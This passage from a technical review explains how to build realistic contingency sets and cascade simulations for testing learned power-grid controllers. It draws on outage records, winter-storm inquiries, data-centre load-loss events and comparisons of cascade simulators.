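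For six outages on the 39-bus grid, exhaustive analysis took 197 minutes and the new method took about half a second, which is nearly 22,000 times faster. Most of the speedup comes from checking 200 combinations instead of 9.4 million. Checking a random sample of 200 would be about as fast, so the severity comparison is better evidence for the method than the run time is.

That comparison depends on how Mai and colleagues measure severity. They add the largest change in active power on any line to the largest deviation in voltage, and at scores in the hundreds the voltage term hardly matters. The score ignores line limits, so a line that goes from 100 to 500 MW scores 400 even if its limit is 600, while one that goes from 95 to 110 with a limit of 100 scores 15. As written, the formula also includes the lines that have been removed, so removing the most heavily loaded line guarantees a high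 score. The results therefore show that the model finds large disturbances, which may not be dangerous.

The study also offers a formula for the number of checks, B. It is the earlier formula for the number of clean runs, except that p is now the probability that a proposal is severe, and the 5% becomes a miss tolerance δ, the accepted chance of finding no severe case:

B ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, this is 12.9, so 13 checks are enough. The formula is correct, but it covers only the chance of finding at least one severe case, whereas the study describes controlling the risk of missing critical events. Suppose 100 severe outages exist and the model is equally likely to propose any of them. Thirteen checks would find about four, and finding all 100 would take about 1,700 on average. Also, p comes from a set of benchmark operating points. If it is 0.05 at the current operating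 point, 13 checks have a 51% chance of finding no severe outages.

Theorem 1 in the study makes a stronger claim, but its proof contains an error. Let δ now be the fraction of all outages that count as severe, and let ε bound the difference between the model's distribution and the true one. The proof correctly shows that the model proposes a severe outage with probability at least q = δ − √(ε/2). The theorem then states that at least (1 − η)m of m proposals are severe, with probability at least 1 − exp(−η²mq/2). But the Chernoff inequality used in this step bounds the chance that the count falls below (1 − η)mq, a fraction of the expected count, so the theorem's figure of (1 − η)m does not follow.

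For a perfect model (ε = 0) with δ = 0.05, m = 2,000 and η = 0.5, the theorem implies that at least 1,000 proposals are almost certainly severe, but the expected number is only 100. The corrected lower bound is 50. Even the corrected theorem gives little reason to use the model, because it assumes that the model closely matches the true distribution, and such a model would propose severe outages no more often than random sampling does. The model is useful because it departs from that distribution, so the evidence for using it has to come from the experiments.

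### Overloads in the first seconds

All these methods compare the grid before an outage with the state in which it settles afterwards. In between, power swings among the generators for some seconds and can overload lines that look safe in both states. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) simulates this interval on a 118-bus grid with 177 lines. A fault reduces one line's coupling to two-thirds of normal for 0.1 seconds on average, and then the line recovers. The score adds up the time each monitored line spends above its limit. The overloaded line was often not the one with the fault, so a static ranking can miss it.

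The results depend heavily on random noise that the simulation adds at the faulted line. The estimated probability that the total overload exceeds five seconds was 1.3% with noise and about 0.001% without it. In the reported comparisons, overloads were larger with noise on 45 monitored lines and larger without it on eight. Almada and colleagues chose the noise strength instead of fitting it to measurements, and they do not claim that the noisy version is more accurate. The model also keeps voltages fixed and leaves out protection. Almada and colleagues propose it as a way to choose cases for detailed simulation, and its probabilities should not be used directly in claims about a controller.

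### When the power flow does not converge

AC power flow sometimes returns no answer for a severe outage. One possible reason is that no answer exists. Consider a source at voltage 1 that supplies a load P, with no reactive demand, over a line of reactance X. The voltage V at the load satisfies

V² = [1 ± √(1 − 4P²X²)] / 2

which has a real solution only if P is at most 1/(2X). Two parallel lines with a reactance of 0.5 each can deliver up to 2 units of power, and one of them alone can deliver 1. If the load is 1.2 and a line trips, no steady state can supply it, and on a real grid the voltage would collapse unless something reduced the load. If the load is 0.98, a solution exists but the voltage is only 0.77, so a case that converges can be unacceptable too. DC power flow would return an answer in both cases.

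The solver can also fail when a solution exists, for instance because it started too far from that solution or because of how the model is set up. About 1,390 of the 57,122 cases that Gràcia-Calvo and colleagues ran ended in numerical errors or without a solution. In most of these, the outage appears to have isolated the slack bus, the node that the calculation uses to balance generation and load. Choosing another slack bus might have solved many of them. Mai and colleagues give every non-convergent case a very high severity during training, but leave these cases out of the curves that compare their model with random sampling. The paper's main result therefore omits about 13% of the model's proposals, which could include both the worst outages and harmless ones on which the solver failed.

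A tester can separate many of these cases by checking whether the grid has split, giving each part its own slack bus, and trying several starting points. If that fails, the tester can lower the load until a solution appears and then raise it in small steps. The level at which the solution disappears gives an estimate of how much load the grid would have to shed. The remaining cases need a simulation of the grid's behaviour over time.

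This matters for learned controllers because Grid2Op ends a run when the power flow has no solution, and benchmarks count that as a failure. Gràcia-Calvo and colleagues had 2.4% of cases unsolved, which is 240 times a target of 1 in 10,000. If a campaign had a similar share, its result would depend almost entirely on how the tester classified the unsolved cases. Counting them all as failures is the cautious choice, and any rule for excusing solver faults has to be set before the campaign begins.

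## What outage records show about equipment that fails together

Ranking outages by severity does not show how likely each combination of outages is. Most combinations never happen, and those that do often have a shared cause, such as a fault on a busbar that disconnects every line attached to the busbar, or a cold spell that cuts the gas supply to twenty power stations. Utilities log the time of each outage, so testers can use these records to estimate which equipment fails together and how often.

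### Lines that trip in the same minute

Protection normally disconnects a faulty line within a fraction of a second. It sometimes disconnects neighbouring lines too, for instance when a breaker sticks and the breakers around it have to open instead. Dobson and colleagues looked for groups of lines disconnected together in records from Bonneville and New York's grid operator. They treated a connected group of lines that tripped in the same minute as one event, and counted 623 events a year. Each pattern in the table is one such event.

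| | Bonneville | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Years of records | 19 | 12 |
| Patterns | 11,836 | 7,362 |
| One line | 93% | 93% |
| Two lines | 5% | 6% |
| Three or more lines | 2% | 1% |
| Fitted exponent s | 4.09 | 4.17 |

Nearly all the patterns are small trees, meaning sets of connected lines that form no loop. In the Bonneville patterns with three or more lines, dispatchers attributed 15% of the outages to lightning and 12% to automatic schemes that trip lines on purpose, and recorded the cause of 11% as unknown.

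The exponent s belongs to a Zipf distribution, in which the probability that a pattern has k lines is

P(k) = 1 / [ζ(s) k^s]

where ζ(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With s = 4.09, doubling the number of lines multiplies the probability by 0.06. That is a steep fall, but large patterns are still far more common than a simple chain of chances would suggest. If each line that tripped had a 7% chance of bringing down one more, Bonneville would see a pattern of ten or more lines about once in 40 million years. The fitted Zipf distribution gives about one in six years. Very few large patterns support this end of the curve, however, and an earthquake caused one of them.

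The method also splits up some simultaneous outages. In 2.6% of the Bonneville groups, the lines were not all connected, so Dobson and colleagues counted each part separately. Most groups contain only one line and can't be split, but at least a quarter of the groups with several lines were in separate parts.

### Combinations that recur

Zhou, Dobson and Wang (2022), in *The most frequent N-k line outages occur in motifs*, kept the unconnected groups and compared the combinations of lines that failed together with all possible combinations. They used 14 years of Bonneville records and counted only the outages that started a cascade. Their network has 528 lines, which form 139,128 possible pairs. Only 2,116 pairs (1.5%) share a substation, but they account for 317 of the 392 recorded double outages (81%). Sets of three lines that meet at one substation make up 0.02% of possible triples but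 58% of recorded triple outages.

Zhou and colleagues call such a spatial pattern a contingency motif if it occurs more than ten times as often as it would if all combinations of the same size were equally likely. The motifs include pairs of lines, three-line stars, three-line chains, triangles, and several four-line patterns. They estimate that a given pair of lines sharing a substation has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of being the next multiple outage, compared with about 3 in 10 million for a given pair five substations apart.

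They then checked how well lists based on these estimates covered the multiple outages of the next five years. A list of 10,000 combinations covered 82% of them, compared with 10% for a random list of the same length. The first 3,000 combinations covered about 70%, compared with 4% for 3,000 chosen at random. A plain list of every pair of lines that share a substation, every three-line star and every triangle had 6,831 entries and covered 78%. In New York, which has 1,695 lines, a list of 10,000 combinations covered 74%.

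These results are strong evidence about which outages to expect, because the later records were not used to make the lists. But coverage measures only how often the listed outages occur, without accounting for the damage they cause. The 22% that the 6,831 entries did not cover could include the outages that are hardest for a controller, so a severity ranking is still needed alongside a motif list.

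### Growing new patterns from one line

The outage records contain too few patterns of five or six lines failing together to make a varied test set, so Dobson and colleagues built a model that generates new ones.

1. Choose a first line at random.
2. Draw the total number of lines from the fitted Zipf distribution.
3. If the total is more than one, add a line that shares a substation with the first.
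4. Attach each further line either at an outer end of the pattern or at a substation where the pattern already has two or more lines. The probability of choosing an outer end is 0.11 for Bonneville and 0.45 for New York.
5. On the Bonneville network, if a line in the pattern has parallel circuits, trip a second circuit with probability 0.07.

Large patterns on the Bonneville network therefore tend to be stars around one substation, while those in New York are more often chains. Dobson and colleagues adjusted the probabilities in step 4 until the generated patterns matched the shares in the records, which are 20% and 53%. The probabilities are lower than the corresponding shares because sometimes only one kind of attachment is possible on the network.

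To test the model, they generated 1,000 sets of patterns for each network and checked whether each set could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the records. A perfect model would fail this check about 5% of the time. The Bonneville sets failed 3% of the time and the New York sets 31%, so the New York model has a small but detectable error. The check compares the patterns' shapes but not their locations, and it uses the same records they used to set the model's parameters.

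The model's main benefit is that it can place a large outage pattern where none has yet occurred. This relies on the assumption that outages spread by the same rules everywhere on the network, so a substation with old breakers gets no higher chance of a large pattern than a new substation with a similar layout.

### Generators and the cold

The usual statistic for a generator is the forced outage rate, the probability that an unplanned failure has made the unit unavailable. The simplest models give each unit a constant rate and assume that units fail independently. *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage* (2026) describes six decades of planning calculations based on this assumption, and argues that, as far as the record shows, independent outages have never caused an actual interruption. Cold weather caused the Texas shortages of 2011 and 2021 by raising demand, freezing power stations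 and cutting the gas supply at the same time.

Even without a shared fuel supply, a rate that depends on temperature changes the result a great deal. *Risk-Aware Dimensioning and Procurement of Contingency Reserve* (2021) gives a way to split an average rate q between normal and adverse hours. If h is the share of hours that are adverse, and F is the share of outages that happen in them, then

adverse rate = qF / h

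normal rate = q(1 − F) / (1 − h)

Suppose a region has 20 units, each out 5% of the time. If they fail independently at a constant rate, the binomial distribution gives a probability of 0.0003 that six or more are out together. Now suppose the rate is 30% in the coldest 1% of hours. To keep the average at 5%, the rate in the other hours must be 4.75%. The probability of six or more outages is 0.58 in the cold hours and 0.00025 in the rest, so overall it is

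0.01 × 0.58 + 0.99 × 0.00025 ≈ 0.006

| | Constant 5% | 30% in the coldest 1% of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more units out | 2.9 hours a year | 53 hours a year |
| Ten or more units out | 1 hour in 88 million | 1 hour in 2,100 |

Cold hours make up 96% of the hours with six or more units out. Only 6% of all outages fall in cold hours (F = 0.06), so an analyst who looks at annual averages could easily overlook them.

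This calculation still assumes that the units fail independently at a given temperature. Suppose ten of them also depend on one gas pipeline that is out of service one hour in 1,000. Pipeline failures alone would then leave ten or more units out 0.1% of the time, about twice as often as the cold does. Each unit's average outage rate would hardly change, so the problem would not show up in the units' individual records.

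The records also understate the effect of cold. NERC records generator outages in a database called GADS. *A multi-stage probabilistic framework to estimate gas-fired generator performance* (2026) explains that plants often file cold-related failures under the equipment that broke, with no mention of the weather. An optional code marks frozen equipment, but plants use it inconsistently.

### Winter storms Uri and Elliott

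After two severe winter storms, NERC and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) collected data on each failed unit. They published their findings in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), which covers Winter Storm Uri in Texas and the south-central United States, and *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), which covers the eastern grid.

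| | Uri | Elliott |
|---|---|---|
| Units affected | 1,045 | 1,702 |
| Outages, output reductions and failed starts | 4,124 | 3,565 |
| Largest unplanned loss at one time | 65,622 MW | 90,500 MW |
| Caused by freezing | 44% | 31% |
| Caused by fuel problems | 31% | 24% |
| Caused by mechanical or electrical faults | 21% | 41% |
| Load deliberately shed | 23,418 MW | 5,400 MW |

In both storms, mechanical and electrical faults became more frequent as the temperature fell, so the cold probably caused more failures than those in the freezing category.

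Most of the fuel problems involved natural gas. During Uri, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half, partly because wells froze or lost power. FERC and NERC found that load shedding cut power to gas facilities that were supplying power stations. This matters for any learned controller that sheds load, because in a simulator without the gas system, disconnecting a district with a gas compressor relieves the grid. On a real grid, it may reduce generation by more than it reduces load.

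Generating units also shared design weaknesses. Wind turbine blades iced up across the region. In Uri, 81% of the freezing failures happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design limit, as did over 75% in Elliott. A tester therefore can't assume that a unit will keep running until the temperature falls to its design limit.

A shared relay setting nearly caused a total blackout in Texas on 15 February 2021. As generators failed in the early hours, the grid's frequency fell below a level at which relays would disconnect another 17,000 MW of generation after nine minutes. It stayed there for more than four minutes before load shedding brought it back above that level.

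Outages during Elliott also exceeded planners' worst case. Including units already out of service, 127,000 MW was unavailable, or 18% of the generation expected for that winter. According to FERC and NERC, this was 32,500 MW more than in the worst case of NERC's assessment for the season. Neighbouring operators could give little help because the same storm had reached them. PJM, which runs the grid in states from New Jersey to Illinois, had to reduce its emergency exports to Tennessee.

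Outages in later storms were smaller. POWER Magazine reported a peak of 71,022 MW in January 2025, and operators did not have to shed load. FERC reported that outages during storms Fern and Gianna in early 2026 were about the same size as in January 2025 and an improvement on earlier storms. Failure rates in the cold were still high in some places. Goggin (2026) testified to Congress that when demand peaked during Fern, outage rates for gas plants were 25% in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers the central plains, 12% in PJM and 7% in the Midcontinent region.

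Meanwhile, average outage rates rose. DiGangi (2026), in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*, reports that unavailable energy increased in 2025 by 39.8 terawatt-hours for coal plants and 19.1 terawatt-hours for gas plants. Annual average outage rates and outages in storms can therefore move in opposite directions, so a tester has to estimate them separately.

### Data centres and inverter plants

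Solar plants, wind plants and data centres connect to the grid through power electronics, whose settings determine how each site responds to a voltage dip. If many sites have similar settings, one dip can disconnect all of them, even if the fault that caused it is routine and protection clears it correctly.

NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes such an event on the eastern grid on 10 July 2024. A surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment at each end of the line tried to reconnect it three times, which produced six short faults in 82 seconds. Protection cleared each fault in less than a tenth of a second, but data centres drawing about 1,500 MW switched to backup power.

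The main cause was a counter in the data centres' control systems. Three voltage dips within a minute typically make a site switch to backup power, where it stays until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for several hours. A test with a single dip would not have revealed this. Among sites without a counter, those with battery systems usually returned to the grid soon after the voltage recovered, while those with flywheel and diesel systems did not.

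A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026 in northern Virginia. PJM reports that a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service, and 2,970 MW of data centres disconnected. With less load to supply, the voltage rose, and the high voltage made another 1,099 MW disconnect, which shows that loads can cascade as well as lines. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, and operators needed nine minutes to restore the required balance between generation and load.

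PJM compares these events to earlier ones with wind and solar plants, whose inverters also had settings that disconnected them during minor disturbances. In 2019, PJM approved voluntary guidelines for keeping such plants connected. Losing generation lowers the frequency and losing load raises it, so training a controller only on generator losses may give it few examples of rising frequency.

A further NERC review from January 2026 describes cryptocurrency mines reducing their load during faults that protection cleared normally (NERC, 2026). PJM's slides on the lessons from NERC's reviews note that transformer windings affect the depth of the voltage dip at each site, and that planned improvements probably won't help when a fault involves several phases (PJM, 2026). A test should therefore vary the type of fault as well as its location.

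In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for these loads. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. PJM does not expect NERC's requirements for staying connected through a disturbance until 2027, so for now a realistic test has to include sites that disconnect early.

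### Putting the groups into a contingency set

Line groups can serve directly as initiating events. On the Bonneville network, a tester could simulate all 6,831 pairs, stars and triangles, and add a random sample of the remaining combinations. The probability that a multiple outage makes the controller fail is then

P(failure) = Σ P(group) × P(failure in that group)

In the Bonneville data, pairs that share a substation account for 58% of multiple outages, three-line stars for 14%, triangles for 0.6% and other combinations for 27%. Suppose a controller never fails on the pairs or triangles, but fails on 1% of the stars and 5% of the rest. It would fail on 1.5% of multiple outages overall, and nine-tenths of those failures would come from combinations outside the three motifs. Testing only the 6,831 most likely combinations would miss most of the failures.

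Fixed lists are less suitable for generators, because a cold spell can disable any of a vast number of combinations. It is better to draw the shared conditions first, such as the temperature and the state of each pipeline, and then draw each unit's outage from its rate under those conditions. The same temperature must also determine the load, since demand peaks in the hours when units fail. Scenarios should also spread the outages over time, because removing all the generation in one step would test a different skill. During Elliott, the Tennessee Valley Authority had lost over 5,000 MW by 6 a.m. and well over 6,000 MW by 10:31 a.m., when it ordered load shedding.

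The simulator should model data centres and inverter plants with rules for when they disconnect, rather than include them in a list of outages, because disconnection depends on the voltage, which the controller influences. For example, a controller that keeps reconnecting a line with a permanent fault causes another voltage dip each time, and could itself trigger the counters that disconnect data centres after repeated dips. The tester could not see this if the scenario fixed the loss of load in advance.

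### What sparse records leave open

The Bonneville records contain 317 double outages at a shared substation, among 2,116 possible pairs, so at least 85% of the pairs never failed together in 14 years. For a pair with no double outages, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/14 a year, or about one every five years, which is too high to be useful. Zhou and colleagues therefore assume that similar pairs are equally likely to fail together. This is reasonable for a whole network, but it may badly underestimate the risk for two lines on the same towers.

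Estimates for larger groups are even less certain. Only 23 recorded events involved four lines, and nine of these were stars, so the 95% interval for the share of stars is about 20% to 61%. Zhou and colleagues left out groups of more than four lines because there were too few to analyse. They also advise separate lists for war, terrorism, solar storms and earthquakes, which may produce patterns that hardly appear in the records. Simulating damage from wind and ice requires a model of the storm.

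The thousands of generator failures in the FERC and NERC inquiries come from very few storms, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent failures would. Elliott was the fifth cold spell in 11 years to endanger the grid, and five events are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in seven years to one a year. Owners have also winterised many plants since Uri, so data from the older storms may overstate how often those plants would fail today.

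The largest recorded loss of data-centre load in PJM grew from 1,500 MW to 3,800 MW in two years as companies connected more data centres, so past events do not show how large the next one could be. A tester could instead add up all the load with similar settings in an area and simulate losing it in a single event. The tester would need to know those settings, which is one reason NERC recommends that, before connecting a large load, utilities require a model of how it responds to disturbances.

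## Simulating how outages spread into a blackout

Losing two lines may cause a brief overload or black out a region, depending on which equipment trips next. A cascade simulator works out that sequence, which a list of initiating outages does not show. Grid2Op stops when a collapse begins, but most cascade simulators go on to estimate how much load the grid loses.

### One cascade, step by step

Most cascade simulators are quasi-steady, meaning they assume the grid settles into a new steady state after each trip, before anything else happens. A typical one works as follows.

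1. Start from an operating point and remove the equipment in the initiating outage.
2. Check whether the grid has split into islands, which are parts with no connection between them.
3. Balance generation and load in each island by adjusting generators, and shed load if that is not enough.
4. Solve the power flow in each island.
5. Trip the overloaded lines.
6. If any line tripped, go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop and add up the lost load.

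In the earlier example, four parallel lines carry 600 MW. If they are the only link to a region with 1,000 MW of load and 400 MW of generation, an initiating outage of lines A and B leaves C and D carrying 300 MW each, above their limits of 220 MW. A simulator then trips both, and the region becomes an island that is short of 600 MW. *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Cotilla-Sanchez, 2024) describes dcsimsep, the simulator that Rezaei and colleagues ran on the Polish grid. It lets generators ramp up for a set time, such as 60 seconds, before it sheds load. If the region's generators can add 50 MW in that time, dcsimsep sheds 550 MW of load, finds no further overloads and stops.

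A real island might not last 60 seconds. Just after a split, its frequency changes at the rate

rate = f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the nominal frequency, ΔP is the difference between generation and load, and E is the kinetic energy of the spinning machines. If the region's machines hold 2,000 megawatt-seconds, the frequency of a 50-hertz grid starts to fall at 50 × 600 / 4,000 = 7.5 hertz per second. It drops by 1 hertz in 0.13 seconds, which leaves relays hardly any time to shed load, so the region could lose all 1,000 MW. A quasi-steady simulator can miss this because it jumps from one balanced state to the next.

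The tripping rule in step 5 also affects the result. Two overloaded lines in series carry the same power, so losing one relieves the other. A simulator that trips all overloaded lines at once removes both, while a simulator that trips one line at a time removes only one.

### What different simulators include

Every simulation technique covers only some of the mechanisms in a cascade, as *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Large Scale Power Grids* (2022) notes. The simplest simulators combine the steps above with DC power flow.

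OPA adds slow changes to the grid over simulated years. Each day it may start a random outage, and it then uses DC power flow and an optimisation program to redispatch generators and shed as little load as possible. Lines that are still at their limits may trip. Between days, load grows a little, and lines that overloaded in a blackout get more capacity. The balance between growth and upgrades determines how close to its limits the grid runs, so the tester does not have to choose that level. A controller that prevents small blackouts could upset this balance, because it also prevents the upgrades those blackouts would trigger. After some years, the grid may run closer to its limits than before.

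Hidden-failure models add faults in the protection system. A relay may have a defect that has no effect until a nearby line trips, and then wrongly disconnects its own healthy line. The simulator gives each line next to an outage a small probability of tripping in this way. With six neighbouring lines and a probability of 1% each, the chance of at least one wrong trip is 5.9%. Realistic probabilities are hard to find because there are no records of undetected defects.

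AC models can also represent failures caused by low voltage. The simulator in *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (Sevak, Jadhav and Bui, 2026) immediately trips lines loaded above 120% of their rating. On the larger of its two test grids, it trips lines loaded between 95% and 120% if the loading lasts two or three rounds. It also counts a bus as failed if its voltage falls below 80% of nominal. The cascade ends when nothing more trips or the power flow diverges, so the simulator cannot follow a voltage collapse to the end.

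Dynamic simulators do not assume a steady state between trips. They calculate each generator's speed from moment to moment with an equation such as

M dω/dt = P_m − P_g − D(ω − 1)

where ω is the speed relative to nominal, P_m the mechanical power going in, P_g the electrical power going out, M the inertia and D the damping. COSMIC, the dynamic simulator that Cotilla-Sanchez compares with dcsimsep, solves such equations together with the AC network equations. It has relays for overheated lines, for voltage below 87% of nominal and for frequency below 98.5%, as well as distance relays, which estimate how far away a fault is.

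| Type of simulator | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| DC quasi-steady | Overloads, islands, approximate load shedding | Voltage, reactive power, power swings |
| OPA | The same, plus effects of load growth and upgrades | Voltage, reactive power, power swings |
| Hidden-failure | Wrong trips near an outage | Whatever its power-flow model leaves out |
| AC quasi-steady | Overloads and low voltage | Power swings, most of a voltage collapse |
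| Dynamic with protection | Swings, frequency, voltage, relay timing | Usually operators' decisions and slow changes over hours |

More detailed simulations require more assumptions. Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, found that the model of customer load significantly affected the risk of cascades. At 90% voltage, a heater draws only 81% of its normal power, which relieves the grid, while equipment with regulated power electronics still draws its normal power. A tester therefore needs to know what kind of load each substation supplies, which few public test grids specify.

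A simulator can also switch methods partway through a cascade. Henneaux distinguishes a fast phase, which begins when electrical dynamics start to dominate and steady-state simulation no longer captures the grid's behaviour. The simulator could use quasi-steady steps for the slow overloads before that point and a dynamic model afterwards.

### How far simulators agree

In *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (Bialek, Ciapessoni and colleagues, 2016), the IEEE's working group on cascading failure surveyed earlier studies but did not run the tools against each other. The group concluded that there was "no consistency in results" between tools, and that nobody yet knew which mechanisms a model needs.

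One study in the survey compared a quasi-steady simulator with a detailed dynamic model of the Italian grid. Their outage sequences matched well early on, when slow overloads dominated, but not later. In another study, engineers had to adjust their component models substantially before their simulation matched the recorded data from the August 1996 blackout in western North America, which cut off 30,390 MW.

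Bialek and colleagues argue that requiring a simulator to reproduce a past blackout exactly is too strict a test, and also not a sufficient one. Whether a line trips can depend on a tiny difference in current, so even the real grid may respond differently to the same fault on two successive days. A model tuned to one blackout may also be wrong about the next. Bialek and colleagues propose comparing statistics instead, such as the distribution of blackout sizes and how strongly outages propagate. Large blackouts are more common in the records than conventional risk analysis predicts, and a simulator that does not reproduce this is not valid for long cascades. A good match is encouraging but does not prove that a simulator is valid, because different errors can cancel out.

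OPA's developers ran this kind of test on a 1,553-bus model, using parameters from data on the western North American grid, and found reasonable agreement with recorded blackout sizes and line outages. The parameters came from the same region as the records, so the test was not fully independent. The records also come from grids with human operators, so they can help validate the grid model but not its interaction with a learned controller.

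The working group later ran several quasi-steady tools on one test grid, the 73-bus RTS-96. In *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies*, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues (2018) report common trends across the tools but also discrepancies, and warn that the choice of tool can affect an engineer's recommendations.

Cotilla-Sanchez used the same grid to compare dcsimsep with COSMIC. He simulated all 7,140 pairs of line outages and an equal number of random triples. He measured agreement on each cascade by dividing the number of later outages that both simulators produced by the number that at least one produced. If one simulator trips lines 1, 2 and 3 and the other trips lines 2, 3 and 4, the agreement is 2/4 = 0.5. Agreement averaged 0.56 for 26 cascades that started with two outages, but 0.17 for 77 that started with three. The two programs share much of their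 code, and he matched their overload relays, so unrelated simulators may agree less.

They agreed much better on which lines matter, with the ten lines that most often started cascades in dcsimsep all among COSMIC's top thirteen. Fitzmaurice, Cotilla-Sanchez and Hines (2012), in *Evaluating the Impact of Modeling Assumptions for Cascading Failure Simulation*, also found substantial agreement between a dynamic and a quasi-steady model, although both models used DC power flow. A third model, in which failures simply spread between connected lines, gave quite different results. A fast simulator therefore seems adequate for finding weak lines, but not for predicting how a particular severe cascade unfolds.

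For this reason, Cotilla-Sanchez recommends using simulators with different levels of detail together. A tester could run the campaign in a fast simulator and repeat some cases in a dynamic one. Repeating only the failures would reveal false alarms but not missed failures, so the tester also has to repeat a random sample of the runs that the controller passed. This takes a lot of computation, because even if 300 sampled runs all pass again, up to 1% of the original passes could still be failures in the dynamic simulator.

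### A billion double failures in Europe

In the largest recent study, *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (*Joule*, 2026), Titz, Kaiser and colleagues used a simple simulator to examine how cutting carbon emissions would change the risk of cascades. They took an open model of the European grid with 600 nodes and 1,042 connections, and used 2013 weather to calculate the cheapest mix of power stations under several emission limits. At every three-hour step, they chose a dispatch that satisfied the N-1 criterion.

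They then simulated about 1.1 billion double line failures for each emissions level. After each failure they recalculated the DC power flow, removed every overloaded line, and repeated this until the overloads stopped or the grid split. They held generation constant throughout. If the grid split, they calculated the initial rate of change of frequency in each island and assumed that any island where this rate exceeded 1 hertz per second would black out completely.

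By the formula above, an island blacks out under this criterion if its imbalance in gigawatts exceeds 4% of its kinetic energy in gigawatt-seconds. In the reference scenario, with emissions at 58% of the 1990 level, the system's kinetic energy never fell below 367 gigawatt-seconds. With zero emissions it fell as low as 180, because wind and solar plants do not supply inertia in the model. At these minimums, the imbalance needed to black out the grid would fall from about 15 GW to 7 GW. Power also travelled further between generators and customers in the zero-emissions scenario, which loaded the lines more heavily.

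Blackouts of all sizes became about ten times as frequent at zero emissions, and splits that cut power to at least 80% of the load became about 100 times as frequent. Titz and colleagues estimate that extra inertia costing about €1.1 billion a year, or new lines costing less than €2.5 billion a year, would bring the risk of severe splits back to the reference level. The new lines help only if operators keep the added capacity in reserve instead of using it for trade.

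These ratios assume that a double failure has already happened and that all pairs are equally likely. In the Bonneville records, most double outages involved lines that share a substation, so the true increase could be larger or smaller than a factor of 100. The result also depends on the threshold of 1 hertz per second. If future equipment tolerated 2 hertz per second, every scenario would have fewer blackouts, and the ratio between scenarios might change.

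Miguel de Simón Martín, an electrical engineer at the University of León, raises another objection in SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026). He considers the analysis detailed and its simplifications acceptable, but points out that linear power flow cannot show voltage instability, which was central to the Iberian blackout of April 2025. Titz and colleagues also attribute that blackout mainly to voltage problems. They chose the linear approximation to keep the calculation manageable, and say they aimed to compare structural changes in the grid, not to reproduce individual events in detail.

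Speed is a good reason to use DC power flow for a billion cases. On the Polish grid, dcsimsep took 0.4 seconds per run, so 1.1 billion runs at that speed would take 14 years on one laptop, and AC or dynamic simulation would take longer. But the comparison between scenarios is reliable only if the risk of voltage collapse changes little as emissions fall, and that cannot be tested with a DC model.

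The study has no controller that acts during the cascade, so its results are mainly useful to a tester as a source of severe scenarios. Titz's research centre in Jülich has published 8.8 gigabytes of results and a link to the code as *Data accompanying 'Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures'* (2026). A tester could pick double failures that split the grid and check whether a controller prevents the split.

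### Adding a controller to the simulation

Human operators are among the hardest parts of a cascade to model, according to Bialek and colleagues. A learned controller is easier to model in one respect, because the tester can run the actual program inside the simulator. But most quasi-steady simulators do not specify how much time passes between rounds, and whether a controller can stop a cascade depends on how much time it has.

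The simulator therefore needs a clock. After each power flow, it estimates when each overloaded line will trip and when the controller's next action will take effect, including delays for measurement, calculation and switching. It applies whichever event comes first and solves the power flow again. In the four-line example, if the relays trip C and D after two minutes, a controller that acts within one minute may be able to keep them in service. If the overload were large enough for the relays to act in half a second, both lines would trip before the controller received new measurements. A simulator that always lets the controller act between rounds would wrongly give it time to intervene in the half-second case.

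The tester also has to limit how much each action can do in the time available. To keep C and D from tripping, the controller must reduce the transfer from 600 MW to 440 MW. If generators in the region can add 10 MW a minute, redispatch provides only 20 MW before the lines trip, so the controller has to shed load for most of the remaining 140 MW. A simulator that applies the whole redispatch at once would show the controller saving the lines without disconnecting any customers.

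Many simulators include some control of their own. OPA, for example, redispatches generators with an optimisation program. If the tester leaves this program in place, it may clear overloads before the learned controller acts, making the controller look more effective than it is. Removing all built-in control would also remove automatic responses that real grids have, such as relays that shed load at low frequency. The best approach is to keep the automatic devices, remove the rules that simulate operators' decisions, and run the same scenarios without the learned controller for comparison.

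Liu and Tian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, built a controller for cascading failures in Grid2Op. Each run begins with the loss of one or two lines. At every step, the controller considers doing nothing, redispatching generators or reconnecting a line. A neural network predicts the next five steps for each option, and the controller carries out the option predicted to be safest, observes the result and plans again. Liu and Tian keep automatic trips separate from the controller's actions in the data.

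To train the network, Liu and Tian replayed each of 2,860 post-outage grid states with eight different actions. Load and generation followed the same course each time, so any differences between the eight outcomes were due to the action alone. A tester could use the same method to compare controllers.

The share of runs that ended in failure fell from 53.3% with no action to 12.2%, and the share with a cascade fell from 51.1% to 7.8%. A version that used the simulator itself for its predictions did only slightly better, at 11.1% and 6.7%. These percentages are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests 90 test runs or a multiple of that. If there were 90, the two versions differ by one run on each measure, and the 95% interval for the 12.2% failure rate is about 6% to 21%. The improvement over taking no action is clearly real, but the runs include no outside faults after the first event, whereas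 a storm can keep causing them.

The predictions of line loading were off by 3.7 percentage points on average. Near a limit, an error of this size can hide an overload, since a line that will reach 102% may be predicted to reach only 98%. Replanning at every step gives the controller a chance to correct such errors, unless protection acts first.

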